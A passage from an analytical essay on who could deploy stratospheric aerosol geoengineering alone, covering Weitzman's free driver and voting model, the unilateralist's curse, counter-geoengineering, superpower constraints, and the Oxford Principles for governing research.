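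Under Weitzman's vote, four of the five nations agree to raise the cooling from 0 to 0.2 °C, which is more than the required three quarters. Only three would raise it further to 0.5 °C, so the cooling stays at 0.2 °C and the average loss is 0.175.

The table also covers λ = 1/4, where too little cooling is three times as bad as too much. A quarter of the votes is then enough to raise the cooling, which reaches 1 °C.

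| Who decides | Average loss if too much is worse (λ = 3/4) | Average loss if too little is worse (λ = 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| The free driver | 0.945 (2 °C) | 0.315 (2 °C) |
| Any nation can veto | 0.185 (0 °C) | 0.555 (0 °C) |
| Weitzman's vote | 0.175 (0.2 °C) | 0.265 (1 °C) |

At λ = 3/4, acting alone is about five times as bad as doing nothing, and the vote is barely better than the veto. At λ = 1/4, acting alone is clearly better than doing nothing. Weitzman acknowledges in a footnote that society might prefer the free driver's level to no cooling.

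This gives the argument from harmful inaction a precise form. Someone who worries about deaths from heat can say that λ ought to be low. In this example, acting alone beats doing nothing once λ falls below 0.37, which means that a degree too little is at least 1.7 times as bad as a degree too much. But a low λ doesn't favour acting alone over voting, because the voting threshold falls too. The free driver does as well as the vote only when λ is 0.2 or less, and by then the vote would choose 2 °C anyway. (The veto gives the best result only in the opposite case, when too much cooling is at least four times as bad as too little.)

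The averages also don't show which nations gain. When λ is 1/4 and the free driver sets the cooling at 2 °C, only the two nations that want the most cooling are better off than they would be with none. The middle nation is equally well off either way, and the other two are worse off.

Hartzmark and Shue get a similar result from a far more detailed model of the world economy, in which a vulnerable country's threat to act alone triggers the cooling. They find that total world welfare is higher with geoengineering than without it, even if there is a 0.5% chance each year that the programme stops for good. The result can reverse if a stop is very likely and would do a lot of damage even at moderate levels of carbon dioxide. The welfare total doesn't show how many countries would be worse off.

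### Three quarters to raise it, one quarter to lower it

Weitzman proposes an international body built on this rule, with λ set "somewhat arbitrarily" at 3/4. Countries would vote in an assembly, with votes perhaps weighted by population. Three quarters of the votes could raise the amount of geoengineering, and one quarter could lower it. An executive would carry out the decisions and penalise countries that disobeyed, and a court would settle disputes. He says a more cautious person might prefer a threshold of 4/5, and a less cautious one 2/3.

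He admits that the proposal is almost surely naive. International votes have seldom had binding force, and he has no good explanation of why a country would give up its power to act alone, except to ask what the alternative is. Ideally, states would agree on λ at a constitutional convention long before anyone was ready to start, while they were still unsure which side they would be on. He does see one advantage over climate treaties, since members wouldn't have to begin by arguing about who pays.

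The result depends on losses that rise linearly and on everyone having the same λ, and Weitzman admits that he can't strongly justify either assumption. A country that relies on the monsoon might fear too much cooling far more than its neighbours do, and then no single threshold would be right for everyone. He also leaves out payments between states and any duty they have not to harm one another.

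The model also leaves out termination shock. Under the rule for lowering, a quarter of the voters could order an abrupt stop, so the assembly would need a limit on how fast it could cut back.

### What if cooling isn't free?

*Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) changes two of Weitzman's assumptions. Its two countries must pay for any cooling they do, and losses grow with the square of the error, so small errors do little harm compared with large ones.

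Free driving then appears only if the countries disagree enough. In one illustration, the two countries want 2 °C of cooling on average. If one wants 2.2 °C and the other 1.8 °C, both cool the planet, but each free rides on the other's effort. Together they reach 1.6 °C, less than the 1.8 °C or so that would be best for the pair.

Once each country's preferred amount of cooling is more than 0.4 °C from the average of the two, the country that wants less stops contributing and the other sets the temperature alone. If they want 3 °C and 1 °C of cooling, for example, the country that wants 3 °C cools the planet by only 2 °C because it pays the whole cost.

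So the free driver problem isn't inevitable, and states that roughly agree may have the opposite problem. But how much states must disagree before the free driver problem arises depends on the price of cooling. If cooling were fifty times cheaper in this illustration, the threshold would drop from 0.4 °C to about 0.01 °C. Weitzman's assumption that cooling is free therefore seems reasonable for SAI, unless other countries make acting alone expensive.

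Heyen and colleagues compare the free driver with a moratorium, under which nobody cools the planet. The moratorium is better for the two countries together only if they disagree strongly. With the same numbers, each country's preference would have to be more than 2.8 °C from the average, so that one wanted more than 4.8 °C of cooling and the other wanted the planet to be more than 0.8 °C warmer. This threshold is very high, partly because their model treats too much cooling and too little as equally bad. Anyone who shares Weitzman's fear of too much cooling would set it lower. If nobody can counteract the cooling, the free driver would always refuse to sign the moratorium.

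Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) found in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* that people playing a geoengineering game in a laboratory experiment also cooled more than was efficient.

### The unilateralist's curse

In Weitzman's model, the free driver wants more cooling than the others and gets it, without anyone making a mistake. But too much cooling can also happen when every government wants what is best for the world, because some of them will be wrong about what that is.

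*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty technologically advanced nations could each release sulphate aerosol. Each considers whether this would do more good than harm. Nineteen conclude that it wouldn't, but the twentieth concludes that it would and releases the aerosol.

They call this the unilateralist's curse. Say the plan is in fact harmful, and each of N actors independently has a probability p of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

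1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten actors each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does is 40%. With twenty actors it is 64%. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or biased towards acting. Their estimates can be right on average, but the actor with the most optimistic estimate decides what happens, and that estimate is likely to be further from the truth when there are more actors.

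Bidders at auctions have the same problem. If a hundred people bid on an oil field based on their guesses of its worth, the one who guesses highest wins and probably pays too much.

A real example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they went on to destroy huge areas of farmland.

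Governments could easily misjudge SAI in good faith, because estimates of the lives it would save are so uncertain. But the 40% figure assumes that the ten actors make their mistakes independently, and governments would probably rely on many of the same climate models. If all ten trusted the same wrong forecast, the chance of someone acting wrongly would be only 5%. The true risk is probably between 5% and 40%. Shared errors also make voting, the usual remedy, less useful, because governments that have made the same mistake would all vote for it.

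Better research should help with the curse by bringing the estimates closer together, but it may do little about a free driver. Hartzmark and Shue point out that research would change a vulnerable country's mind only if it showed that cooling would hurt that country more than continued warming would. Evidence of harm to other countries might not be enough.

### One mistaken veto

The curse also works in reverse when every member of a group can block a plan. The most pessimistic member then decides, and a good plan fails whenever one member wrongly thinks it is bad. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, a god who could return from the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him. Everything wept except one giantess, so Baldr could not return.

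The paper also gives the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes are plainly about national interest, but governments often defend their vetoes as serving the common good, and some governments may mean it.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If ten countries can each block a beneficial cooling programme and each has a 5% chance of wrongly doing so, there is a 40% chance that at least one will block it. If all 193 members of the United Nations had a veto, even a 1% chance of error each would block a good programme 86% of the time. Requiring everyone's consent therefore doesn't avoid the curse. It makes the group too likely to do nothing, which is a serious fault if inaction is harmful.

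### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone, or block something alone, should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias if everyone did the same. They suggest several ways to do this.

The obvious remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This can be slow, though, and the actors may not know who the others are. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as with a recipe for a biological weapon, but that is less of a problem for climate models. People also often still disagree after they have all seen the same facts.

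Actors who can't reach agreement, or can't even talk, can still correct their own estimates. Experienced bidders do this at auctions by offering less than they think the item is worth. A government could similarly consider that, if it turned out to be the only one that wanted to use solar geoengineering, it had probably overestimated the benefits.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an actor's estimate of a plan's value should be before it acts, in a simple case where the plan is as likely to be bad as good and the estimates are only moderately reliable. An actor who is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. If two actors can act, the estimate should be above 0.54 times the typical error, and if four can, it should be above the typical error itself. They doubt that many people could apply this in practice, because it requires a good idea of how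 many others could act and how wrong everyone tends to be, and the effects of a real policy can rarely be captured by a single number.

It is simpler to keep your own opinion but let someone else decide, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting only the tallest person able to act decide would remove the curse, because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else. A majority vote is better still. It follows the middle estimate, so one wild guess can't change the outcome. In the paper's calculations for five actors, it does nearly as well as if everyone had known the true value.

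Groups have sometimes shown this kind of restraint. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could meet to discuss the dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. If no such meeting is possible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining a vote, and acting only if you think most of the others who could act would approve.

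They recommend an ordinary majority, whereas Weitzman wants three quarters. Both recommendations can be right because they address different problems. If governments share a goal and disagree only about the facts, the middle estimate is a good guide, so there is no reason to require more than half the votes. A higher threshold makes sense if governments have different interests and too much cooling hurts the losers more than it helps the winners. Real disputes about SAI would involve both kinds of disagreement, so no single threshold is clearly correct.

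It is also unclear who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, three governments could decide for billions of people. That would skew the result too, because a country that had long thought geoengineering was a bad idea may never have built the aircraft, and so would have no vote. But if four nations agree to respect a vote and a fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result, it seems unfair to let the fifth vote.

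All these remedies depend on goodwill. A government that wants 2 °C of cooling for the sake of its own farmers has no reason to lower its estimate or to imagine a vote that it would lose. The principle of conformity is advice for well-meaning actors, so restraining a free driver would take a rule that somebody could enforce.

### Is acting alone usually bad?

A common objection is that history is full of people who were right to ignore everybody else. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, adds Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, among others. It also notes that an earlier draft of the paper conceded that the principle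 might have told Galileo to obey the Church. The post argues that punishment, loyalty and conformity already discourage people from acting alone, so another reason for deference would mostly slow progress.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They also accept that the curse could have done some good overall, if people in the past were much too deferential and the curse happened to counteract that. The Ellsberg case looks different if the imaginary voters include the American public as well as officials with security clearance.

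The examples in the post are also rather unlike SAI, because none of them exposed the whole world to a new danger. Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, which a hospital could try on one ward and drop if it failed. Tubman and Schindler rescued people who wanted to be rescued, from persecutors whose objections deserved no weight. According to the post, some areas, such as weapons technology, do call for more caution, but people already understand the risks there. "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," from a comment on the post, is a sensible compromise.

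In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016), a researcher at Oxford, agrees that the argument is correct but thinks that existing institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because years of safety tests will follow. Similarly, even if most cities could afford to start a geoengineering project, Armstrong finds it very unlikely that any of them would do so while the rest of the world objected, because countries usually handle such matters through long and tedious negotiations.

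But Armstrong also says the curse is most dangerous when there is a small chance of an extreme disaster, when regulation is weak, and when the technology is new. He gives future AI as an example of all three. Solar geoengineering arguably fits all three too, and it has no equivalent of the drug trials that would catch the chemist's mistake. He may still be right that no city would get away with it, but that depends on who could carry out such a project and what others could do to stop them.

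## Who could cool the planet alone, and could others stop them?

Weitzman's free driver only has to want more cooling than everyone else. A real one would also need special aircraft, airfields in the right places, and a way to cope with any governments that wanted it to stop. Very few countries could manage all of that.

### What would it cost?

Nobody yet makes an aircraft that could deliver the material at 20 kilometres. Airliners and business jets can't reach that height even after heavy modification, and fighters that get near it can't stay there. Rockets and naval guns could lift the material, but they would cost more than ten times as much per tonne as planes. So most plans assume a new plane that weighs about as much as a narrow-body airliner, with twice the wing area and four engines instead of two.

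Developing the plane would be fairly cheap by aerospace standards, because it would have only one task. A programme to halve the rate of warming from the day it began would cost roughly $3.5 billion to start, then about $300 million to run in its first year and $4 billion in its fifteenth, in 2018 prices. By then, 95 planes would be keeping the world 0.3 °C cooler. Around 50 countries spend more than $3 billion a year on their armed forces, so cost alone wouldn't stop many medium-sized states.

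Cooling the planet faster costs more. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, put the direct cost of a large programme at tens of billions of dollars a year, which they think the largest companies and richest individuals might just be able to afford. (This Smith is Wake Smith of Yale, not the philosopher.)

Some engineers want to replace sulphur with manufactured solid particles, which could be easier to control. *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (2026) estimates that spreading 10 million tonnes of them a year would take about 500 aircraft, each making roughly 1,000 flights with 20 tonnes on board. The target cost for the flying is at most a few dollars per kilogram, or tens of billions of dollars a year. The particles could cost more than the flights. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) puts the bill at around $100 billion a year at full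 scale, mainly for manufacturing. In a sulphur programme, the sulphur is so cheap that it makes up only about 3% of the running costs.

Even $100 billion is only a tenth of what Hartzmark and Shue think it costs to cut emissions. But it is roughly what Russia spent on its armed forces in 2023, and few of the hot countries that might want cooling most could afford that every year. The cheap version uses sulphur, which has known side effects. *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies* argues that there may be fewer "low-risk" ways to run SAI than the literature suggests, especially with solid particles.

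These figures cover little beyond getting the material into the stratosphere. Monitoring the effects might add $3 billion a year, more than doubling the average cost of the slow programme. Nobody has included the cost of guarding the airfields, or of whatever other countries might do in response.

### Could anyone do it in secret?

A country almost certainly couldn't cool the planet in secret. Even a slow programme would need eight airliner-sized planes making about 4,000 flights from two bases in its first year, to cool the planet by 0.02 °C. By the fifteenth year, it would need 60,000 flights a year.

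A careful programme would also need bases across a wide range of latitudes. One common design releases the gas at 15° and 30° north and south of the equator. In the Americas, that means bases from about Houston to the northern tip of Uruguay, and in Africa from Cairo to Durban. No country spans that range, so several host governments would have to know about it.

A less careful actor could fly everything from one island on the equator. If it released the gas overhead, each tonne would cool less, so it would need more flights. If it flew to better latitudes first, it might have to send planes 2,000 miles in each direction, roughly doubling the fleet and the cost. Either choice would make the programme easier to spot.

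A rushed or isolated government might still prefer a single base, which would require fewer foreign partners than a well-designed deployment but could harm people in other countries. For example, a country that flew only from its own territory in the north could push the tropical rains away from the Sahel.

Spotting the planes is also easier than working out which country's particles are having which effects. Winds mix the aerosol until nobody can trace it to its source, which would matter if two countries were injecting at once and each blamed the other for a drought. *From Particles to Policy* proposes tagging the particles so that inspectors could check how much each country had released, but this works only if every country agrees to use the tags.

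### Ten countries with the aircraft, two with the power

Horton, Smith and Keith ask who could cool the planet by 1 °C by 2050 while other countries did their best to prevent it. That is about 0.5 °C per decade, more than twice the current rate of warming. They don't think anyone should do this, but they chose the case because some influential people have suggested something similar, and because it seems to be about the most extreme programme that is politically realistic.

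Cooling the planet would take 1 to 10 million tonnes of sulphur a year and a fleet of just under a hundred to several hundred aircraft. Horton and colleagues found that only ten countries have companies that could design such planes or their engines: the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, India and Brazil. These companies depend so heavily on government contracts that none would be likely to build the fleet if its government objected. A billionaire who wanted to act alone would have to buy planes from one of them, so Horton and colleagues largely dismiss that possibility too. They admit that an unexpected invention could change this.

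Even ten may be too many. The only countries they name as makers of both airframes and engines are the United States, China, Russia, France and Germany. Britain and Japan might need foreign airframes, while Canada, India and Brazil might need foreign engines, and a hostile government could refuse to sell them.

Airfields are less of an obstacle. The planes need bases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres, and six of the ten countries already have access to some. India may be close enough to the equator to operate from its own territory. Germany, Japan and Canada are rich enough that they could probably find a country to host their planes.

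But a country with the planes and bases would still have to keep flying while others tried to stop it. Horton and colleagues argue that only the United States and China could do this, because they are so much stronger than other countries. Adjusted for local prices, the American economy was worth about $27 trillion in 2023 and the Chinese economy about $33 trillion, with India third at $13 trillion. The United States spent $916 billion on defence, China $269 billion and Russia, the next largest, $109 billion.

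Horton and colleagues imagine that India starts a solar geoengineering programme and both superpowers, the United States and China, object. India's drug industry makes medicines for much of the world, but China could cut off the ingredients it relies on. India's armed forces need Russian equipment and spare parts, and China could disrupt those supplies too, because Russia has come to depend on it since invading Ukraine. Both superpowers could also attack India's computer networks. Horton and colleagues conclude that India would almost certainly have to give up.

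I'd be less confident than that, because some of these measures would hurt the countries that used them.

Cutting off India's supply of drug ingredients would leave patients in other countries without medicine, and a government whose cities were becoming too hot to live in might endure severe sanctions. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions that both the US and China had voted for. But a bomb stays useful once it is built, while a cooling programme would have to keep aircraft flying for decades from airfields everyone can see, so its opponents would have much longer to put pressure on it.

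### What the superpowers stopped in the Cold War

Horton and colleagues test their argument on the Cold War, the last period with two superpowers, by looking at activities that could have damaged places or resources that all countries share.

Both superpowers wanted scientific research in Antarctica, but seven countries' territorial claims hindered it. In 1959, the twelve countries working there discussed a plan to set the claims aside. Argentina, Australia and Chile resisted. Once the Soviet Union had quietly accepted the plan, the United States publicly pressed the three countries and they gave in. The research went ahead under the Antarctic Treaty.

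The countries testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere did eventually stop. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to end their atmospheric tests, partly because people feared fallout and partly to keep other countries from getting the bomb. France and China refused to sign. In 1974, after years of protests and legal action by Australia and New Zealand at the International Court of Justice, France announced that it would move its tests underground. China moved its own in 1980. The United States had secretly helped France test underground and probably helped China too.

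This fits the theory, but it isn't very reassuring about SAI. France held out for 11 years and China for 17, long enough to cool the planet by half a degree or more at the speed Horton and colleagues consider. Both countries also got what they wanted, since they could develop their weapons underground. A country that wants a cooler climate has no such substitute, although richer countries could offer it help with adapting to the heat or a say in a joint programme. The superpowers' efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons also didn't stop India, Pakistan or, probably, Israel from acquiring them.

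### Starting small

The argument that only two countries could act alone applies to a large, fast, worldwide programme. Horton and colleagues say it doesn't cover regional cooling over the poles or a programme that builds up over several decades.

They worry that a country could start smaller. It could inject enough aerosol to have a measurable effect worldwide, but little enough to argue that it was not doing its neighbours significant harm, which would breach international law. All ten countries could do this. The superpowers might not care enough to stop it, and once it began, other governments might get used to the idea or turn against it.

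The slow programme described above shows how this might work. It adds 0.02 °C of cooling each year, so no single year gives anyone a strong reason for a confrontation. After 15 or 20 years, though, it would be masking 0.3 or 0.4 °C of warming, and a sudden permanent stop would be dangerous. Opponents who wanted to end the programme would then have to arrange a gradual phase-out. They would have been freer to act at the start, but that is also when they had the least reason to.

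Polar cooling could divide governments in a different way. In *Climate Intervention at High Latitudes*, a fictional security exercise set in 2030, a group of governments and companies led by Canada and Britain proposes urgent SAI over the Arctic to save sea ice and slow the melting of Greenland. The group also asks other countries for their support. Canada and Britain are believable leaders for such a plan, since both are on the list of ten, neither is a rogue state, and they wouldn't need bases in the tropics. But the Sahel could lose rain in this case too, so people there would have good reason to want a say.

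### Balloons and billionaires

The Belfer Center at Harvard has noted that most scenarios for deployment assume a state does it. In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Wagner (2019) consider what would happen if large numbers of people did it instead, perhaps with small high-altitude balloons. Environmental groups or individuals could launch the balloons, and some governments might tolerate this or secretly pay for it. Reynolds and Wagner conclude that this approach looks technically possible and economically feasible, and that governments could find it very expensive to control.

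Balloons avoid the need for aircraft that only a few companies can make, but they are much more expensive. Professional balloons cost around $40,000 for each tonne they lift, nearly 30 times as much as purpose-built planes. At the Royal Society's figure of 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year for 1 °C of cooling, they would cost $320 to $640 billion a year. Amateurs might do it for less, but they would need a huge number of launches. Make Sunsets sells credits by the gram, so to reach even the lower tonnage, everyone on Earth would have to buy about a thousand credits a year.

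Even a large group of people launching sulphur with balloons probably couldn't control the world's temperature, but they could still cause political trouble, particularly if a government was using them to hide its own role. If a country suffered a severe drought while its neighbour's citizens were launching sulphur, it might respond before scientists could explain that the amounts were too small to matter.

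Rich individuals may have more influence through governments than against them. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that a billionaire or small state is unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature outright. But a billionaire who can't buy a fleet could still pay for the research and the prototype, then persuade a friendly government to do the rest. The Planetary Security Initiative's *From a climate tool to an instrument of power* (2026) summarises a French report on defence and climate that warns that private actors are gaining influence over solar geoengineering and making it part of a wider ideology of accelerating technology.

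### Undoing somebody else's cooling

In 1961 the United States tried to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit. The Air Force wanted to bounce radio signals off them if a war cut its other communications. Astronomers complained that the needles would interfere with their work, and *Pravda* ran the headline "U.S.A. Dirties Space". The needles failed to disperse, so the Americans planned a second launch. In July 1962 the Soviet Union said it would destroy any new belt by putting other needles into orbit in the opposite direction.

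The Americans evidently didn't believe this. They launched again in May 1963, the experiment worked, and the Soviets wrote a letter of complaint to the UN. Horton and colleagues use this episode, Project West Ford, as their example of superpowers disagreeing. France later suggested a compromise that would require countries to consult others before a potentially harmful experiment in space but give nobody a veto. Both superpowers accepted it, and no country has ever formally used the consultation rule.

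A country that disliked somebody else's SAI could make the same kind of threat using counter-geoengineering. The country might release a powerful but short-lived greenhouse gas to warm the planet again, or spray something that made the droplets fall out of the stratosphere sooner. Nobody has developed either method for use.

Heyen and colleagues built their two-country model to find out what such a threat would do. In the illustration used earlier, each country does best when its own contribution gᵢ is twice the gap between the cooling it wants, xᵢ, and the total cooling it gets, G:

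gᵢ = 2(xᵢ − G)

When the two countries wanted 3 °C and 1 °C of cooling, the first cooled the planet by 2 °C. If warming the planet were also possible and cost as much as cooling it, the first country would produce 2.8 °C of cooling, the second would cancel 1.2 °C of it, and the planet would end up 1.6 °C cooler.

That is closer to what the second country wanted, but the effort costs so much that it ends up slightly worse off than if counter-geoengineering were impossible, and the first country ends up much worse off. The second country's threat is believable here, since it would gain by cancelling part of any fixed amount of cooling, but the first country responds by cooling more. Heyen and colleagues call this a climate clash.

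When the countries disagree more strongly, the prospect of a clash can make them negotiate. If one wants 4 °C of cooling and the other wants none, a clash would be so damaging that even the first country would rather sign a moratorium, which it would never do if nobody could fight back. With these numbers, it becomes willing to sign once each country's preference is about 1.8 °C from the average of the two. But the moratorium isn't necessarily a good result. In the 4 °C case, the two countries' combined losses would be smaller if the free driver got its way, because in the model too little cooling is as bad as too much.

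The model also assumes that warming fully cancels the effects of cooling. But a greenhouse gas could bring the temperature back up and still leave the world drier, because for the same change in temperature, SAI reduces rainfall by more than the gas increases it. Two countries could therefore cancel out each other's effect on temperature and still ruin harvests in a third.

In some versions of the laboratory experiment by Abatayo and colleagues, players could counteract what others had done. This caused heavy losses and left some players with far less than others. The researchers attributed the losses partly to the incentives and partly to players' behaviour. When counteracting was possible, larger groups did even worse than pairs. The players were students playing for small sums, and governments can talk for years before they act. Still, the experiment gives little support to the idea that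 the threat of retaliation will keep everyone calm.

### Small clubs

A country too weak to act alone could look for partners. In *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, Ricke, Moreno-Cruz and Caldeira (2013) assume that powerful countries would step in if a small actor's cooling harmed much of the world. They use climate model results to work out which groups of regions would want to cooperate, given that different regions prefer different amounts of cooling.

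"Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation" finds that a group would want to be just powerful enough to go ahead with geoengineering, and no bigger. Each new member would pull the temperature towards its own preference, so existing members would rather keep out anyone who disagreed with them. Climate treaties have the opposite problem, because their members want everyone to join and share the cost.

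Such a club is a free driver made up of several countries. It might be better than a single country acting alone, since the members have to compromise with each other, but the excluded countries get no more say. A club could also look respectable from the outside. A dozen governments that wanted the same temperature could hold votes and publish minutes while still choosing the climate for everyone else.

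Hartzmark and Shue expect the threat of acting alone to help bring such groups together. If other countries believe that a badly overheated state will start cooling the planet alone, they may organise a joint programme first to have some control over the cooling. This works only if the threat is believable. If Horton and colleagues are right, a hot country's threat to run a large programme could be believable only if the superpowers were divided or didn't much care. A threat to run a small programme is more believable, because more countries could carry one out.

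### If the United States and China disagree

Horton and colleagues don't think anyone can know in advance whether one superpower could stop the other, but they think trying would be dangerous. Each step would worry the other side, because the engines would be advanced military technology and the remote airfields could serve other purposes. They think a war over SAI alone is unlikely, but that SAI could trigger a war between countries that already had many reasons to distrust each other.

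Uncertainty about what causes bad weather makes this worse. If China began SAI and the American Midwest had three years of drought, nobody could quickly prove that the drought would have happened anyway. Many scenario exercises about solar geoengineering include international tension, disinformation and possibly military conflict, even though their designers are usually looking for ways to govern the technology rather than exploring everything that could go wrong.

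Others expect governments to care about more than the temperature. The Wire China (2022) quotes a 2021 American intelligence assessment that warned of an "increasing chance that countries will unilaterally test and deploy large-scale solar geoengineering". It also reports that some security experts fear states could use the threat of geoengineering for blackmail. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026), a collection of articles for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that both states and companies increasingly seem to be looking for a strategic advantage. If so, a government might build the aircraft just so that a rival wasn't the only one to have them.

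SAI would make a poor weapon because the droplets spread around the hemisphere, so an attacker couldn't aim them at one country and would be under them too. The more plausible danger is that a state would use the programme as leverage, for instance by offering to change the pattern of cooling in return for trade concessions.

When Horton and colleagues wrote, neither superpower had an official position on solar geoengineering, and officials in both seemed to know little about it. The researchers want American and Chinese scientists and former officials to start talking informally before this changes. If neither government came to feel strongly about it, the other eight countries would have much more freedom.

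### How much of the free driver is left?

The country that wants the most cooling, among those that nobody can stop, would set the temperature. This corrects Weitzman's prediction that whichever country wants the most cooling overall would set it.

This can make a big difference. Take the earlier example of five nations that want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 °C of cooling, with too much cooling three times as bad as too little. With a free driver, they get 2 °C and an average loss of 0.945. If the nations wanting 0.5 and 1 °C are superpowers that can stop any of the others but not each other, cooling stops at 1 °C and the average loss falls to 0.395. If each superpower can also stop the other, cooling stops at 0.5 °C and the loss falls to 0.22, not far from the 0.175 that Weitzman's vote would achieve. But if one of the superpowers is the nation that wants 2 °C, and the other can't stop it, cooling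 still reaches 2 °C and the average loss is still 0.945.

The unilateralist's curse is also weaker when fewer actors can go ahead alone. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with two actors and 40% with ten. More actors could make a small start than could run a large, fast programme, so a small start carries more of this risk. That is the strongest reason to keep worrying about free drivers even if Horton and colleagues are right about everything else.

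Letting the most powerful countries decide would also be an unfair way to make the decision. Horton and colleagues admit that leaving it to two superpowers would reinforce existing patterns of domination and take influence away from the countries that did least to cause climate change. They hope that the United States and China might compete for support by binding themselves to institutions in which weaker countries have a real say. Perhaps they will, but a superpower that can stop all other countries from acting has little need to seek their agreement.

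## What do the Oxford Principles and rival sets of rules require?

In December 2009, five academics in Britain sent Parliament a short list of rules for research on geoengineering. The rules soon became known as the Oxford Principles, and they remain the best-known attempt to set out how the world should decide about geoengineering, rather than leaving the decision to whoever has the means to do it.

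### From a memorandum to government policy

Earlier that year, the Royal Society had published *Geoengineering the climate*. The report concluded that social, legal and political issues would matter as much as science in deciding whether geoengineering was acceptable, and it recommended rules for research and any later use. A House of Commons committee then opened an inquiry into regulation. Rayner, Redgwell and colleagues (2009) responded with the principles in *Memorandum on draft principles for the conduct of geoengineering research*. Steve Rayner, who studied science and society, and Catherine Redgwell, an international lawyer, had both worked on the Royal Society report. Their co-authors were an ethicist, a psychologist of risk, and an expert on making the oceans absorb more carbon dioxide.

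The committee endorsed all five principles in March 2010 but said some needed further development. The government accepted them in September and suggested four more. The University of Oxford's *Guiding the Governance of Climate Geoengineering RD&D, Using the Oxford Principles*, written to show the impact of the university's research, concludes that proper governance is now a precondition for responsible work in Britain. That is a generous reading, since the government had only welcomed the principles as a basis for developing regulation later.

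Rayner, Heyward and colleagues (2013) gave the fullest explanation of the principles in *The Oxford Principles*. They say they assume very little, only that some research should take place and that both research and any deployment should be governed. They take no side on whether anyone should deploy geoengineering.

The original memorandum leans slightly further towards supporting research. Its preamble argues that refusing to do research wouldn't make people less likely to resort to geoengineering, but would leave them with less evidence when they did. This is close to the "arm the future" argument that Gardiner criticised. The preamble also notes that there was no empirical evidence that research would weaken emission cuts, but this was weak reassurance in 2009, when governments had seen very little research they could react to.

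### Geoengineering as a public good

Under the first principle, public bodies, national or international, should regulate geoengineering in the public interest, though private companies may help to deliver it. This is because everyone, including people not yet born, has an interest in a stable climate. Rayner and colleagues infer a presumption against giving any company or individual exclusive control of the technology. They would allow patents, but might restrict them to keep access fair.

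They leave open what it means to regulate something "for the benefit of all", and mention three possible standards:

- Everyone must benefit equally.
- Some people may benefit more than others, but nobody may end up worse off.
- Some people may end up worse off, provided that it would be possible in principle to compensate them, even if nobody actually does.

Whether SAI is acceptable depends heavily on which standard applies. In the main model used by Harding and colleagues, cooling raises the risk of death for 35% of the world's people, so SAI would fail the first two standards unless those people were compensated. Letting the planet warm would fail both standards too. The third standard is so weak that a free driver acting alone could meet it if the total gains were large enough. None of the three helps much when every option harms somebody and the losers may never be compensated.

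### Three kinds of consent

Under the second principle, researchers should "wherever possible" notify and consult the people their work affects, and ideally get their informed consent beforehand. Who is affected depends on the method. Burying carbon dioxide under one country would probably need only national or local agreement, while putting aerosols in the stratosphere would probably need global agreement.

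The underlying value is legitimacy, in particular the idea that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Rayner and colleagues don't settle whether "affected" covers only material effects or also offence to someone's moral or cultural beliefs, which would bring in many more people. They do say that anyone an outdoor experiment might directly affect should be heard, partly because companies and governments have often put hazardous technology in the poorest places.

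They also point out that consent means different things in different political cultures. Patients give explicit consent before an operation. People show revealed consent through their behaviour in a market, for example by buying a product whose risks they know about. People who accept an authority as legitimate count as giving hypothetical consent to its decisions, even those they dislike.

Only hypothetical consent could work for a decision about the global temperature. Nobody could get explicit consent from eight billion people. Revealed consent makes sense only if people can decline what they are offered, and nobody can opt out of the climate.

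Hypothetical consent therefore offers a solution to the problem that no option has everyone's agreement. A global body could legitimately cool the planet over some people's objections, just as a parliament can raise taxes, but only if the people affected already accept its authority. A state acting alone might have that authority over its own citizens, but not over people in other countries.

As worded, though, the second principle protects people affected by research but not people affected by a decision to block or delay it. If a regulator stops an experiment, nobody has to consult the labourer in Delhi who might have been safer in a cooler world. The value behind the principle covers both groups, because a refusal affects people too. When inaction is harmful, a fair process has to hear from both.

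### No exception for national security

The third principle requires researchers to disclose their plans in full and publish all their results, including negative ones. Rayner and colleagues had in mind drug companies that hid the results of failed trials. They argue that telling people about a decision shows them respect even if they have no direct say in it, and that uninformed people are easy to exploit or patronise. The rule covers computer models as well as outdoor tests and has no exception for "national security".

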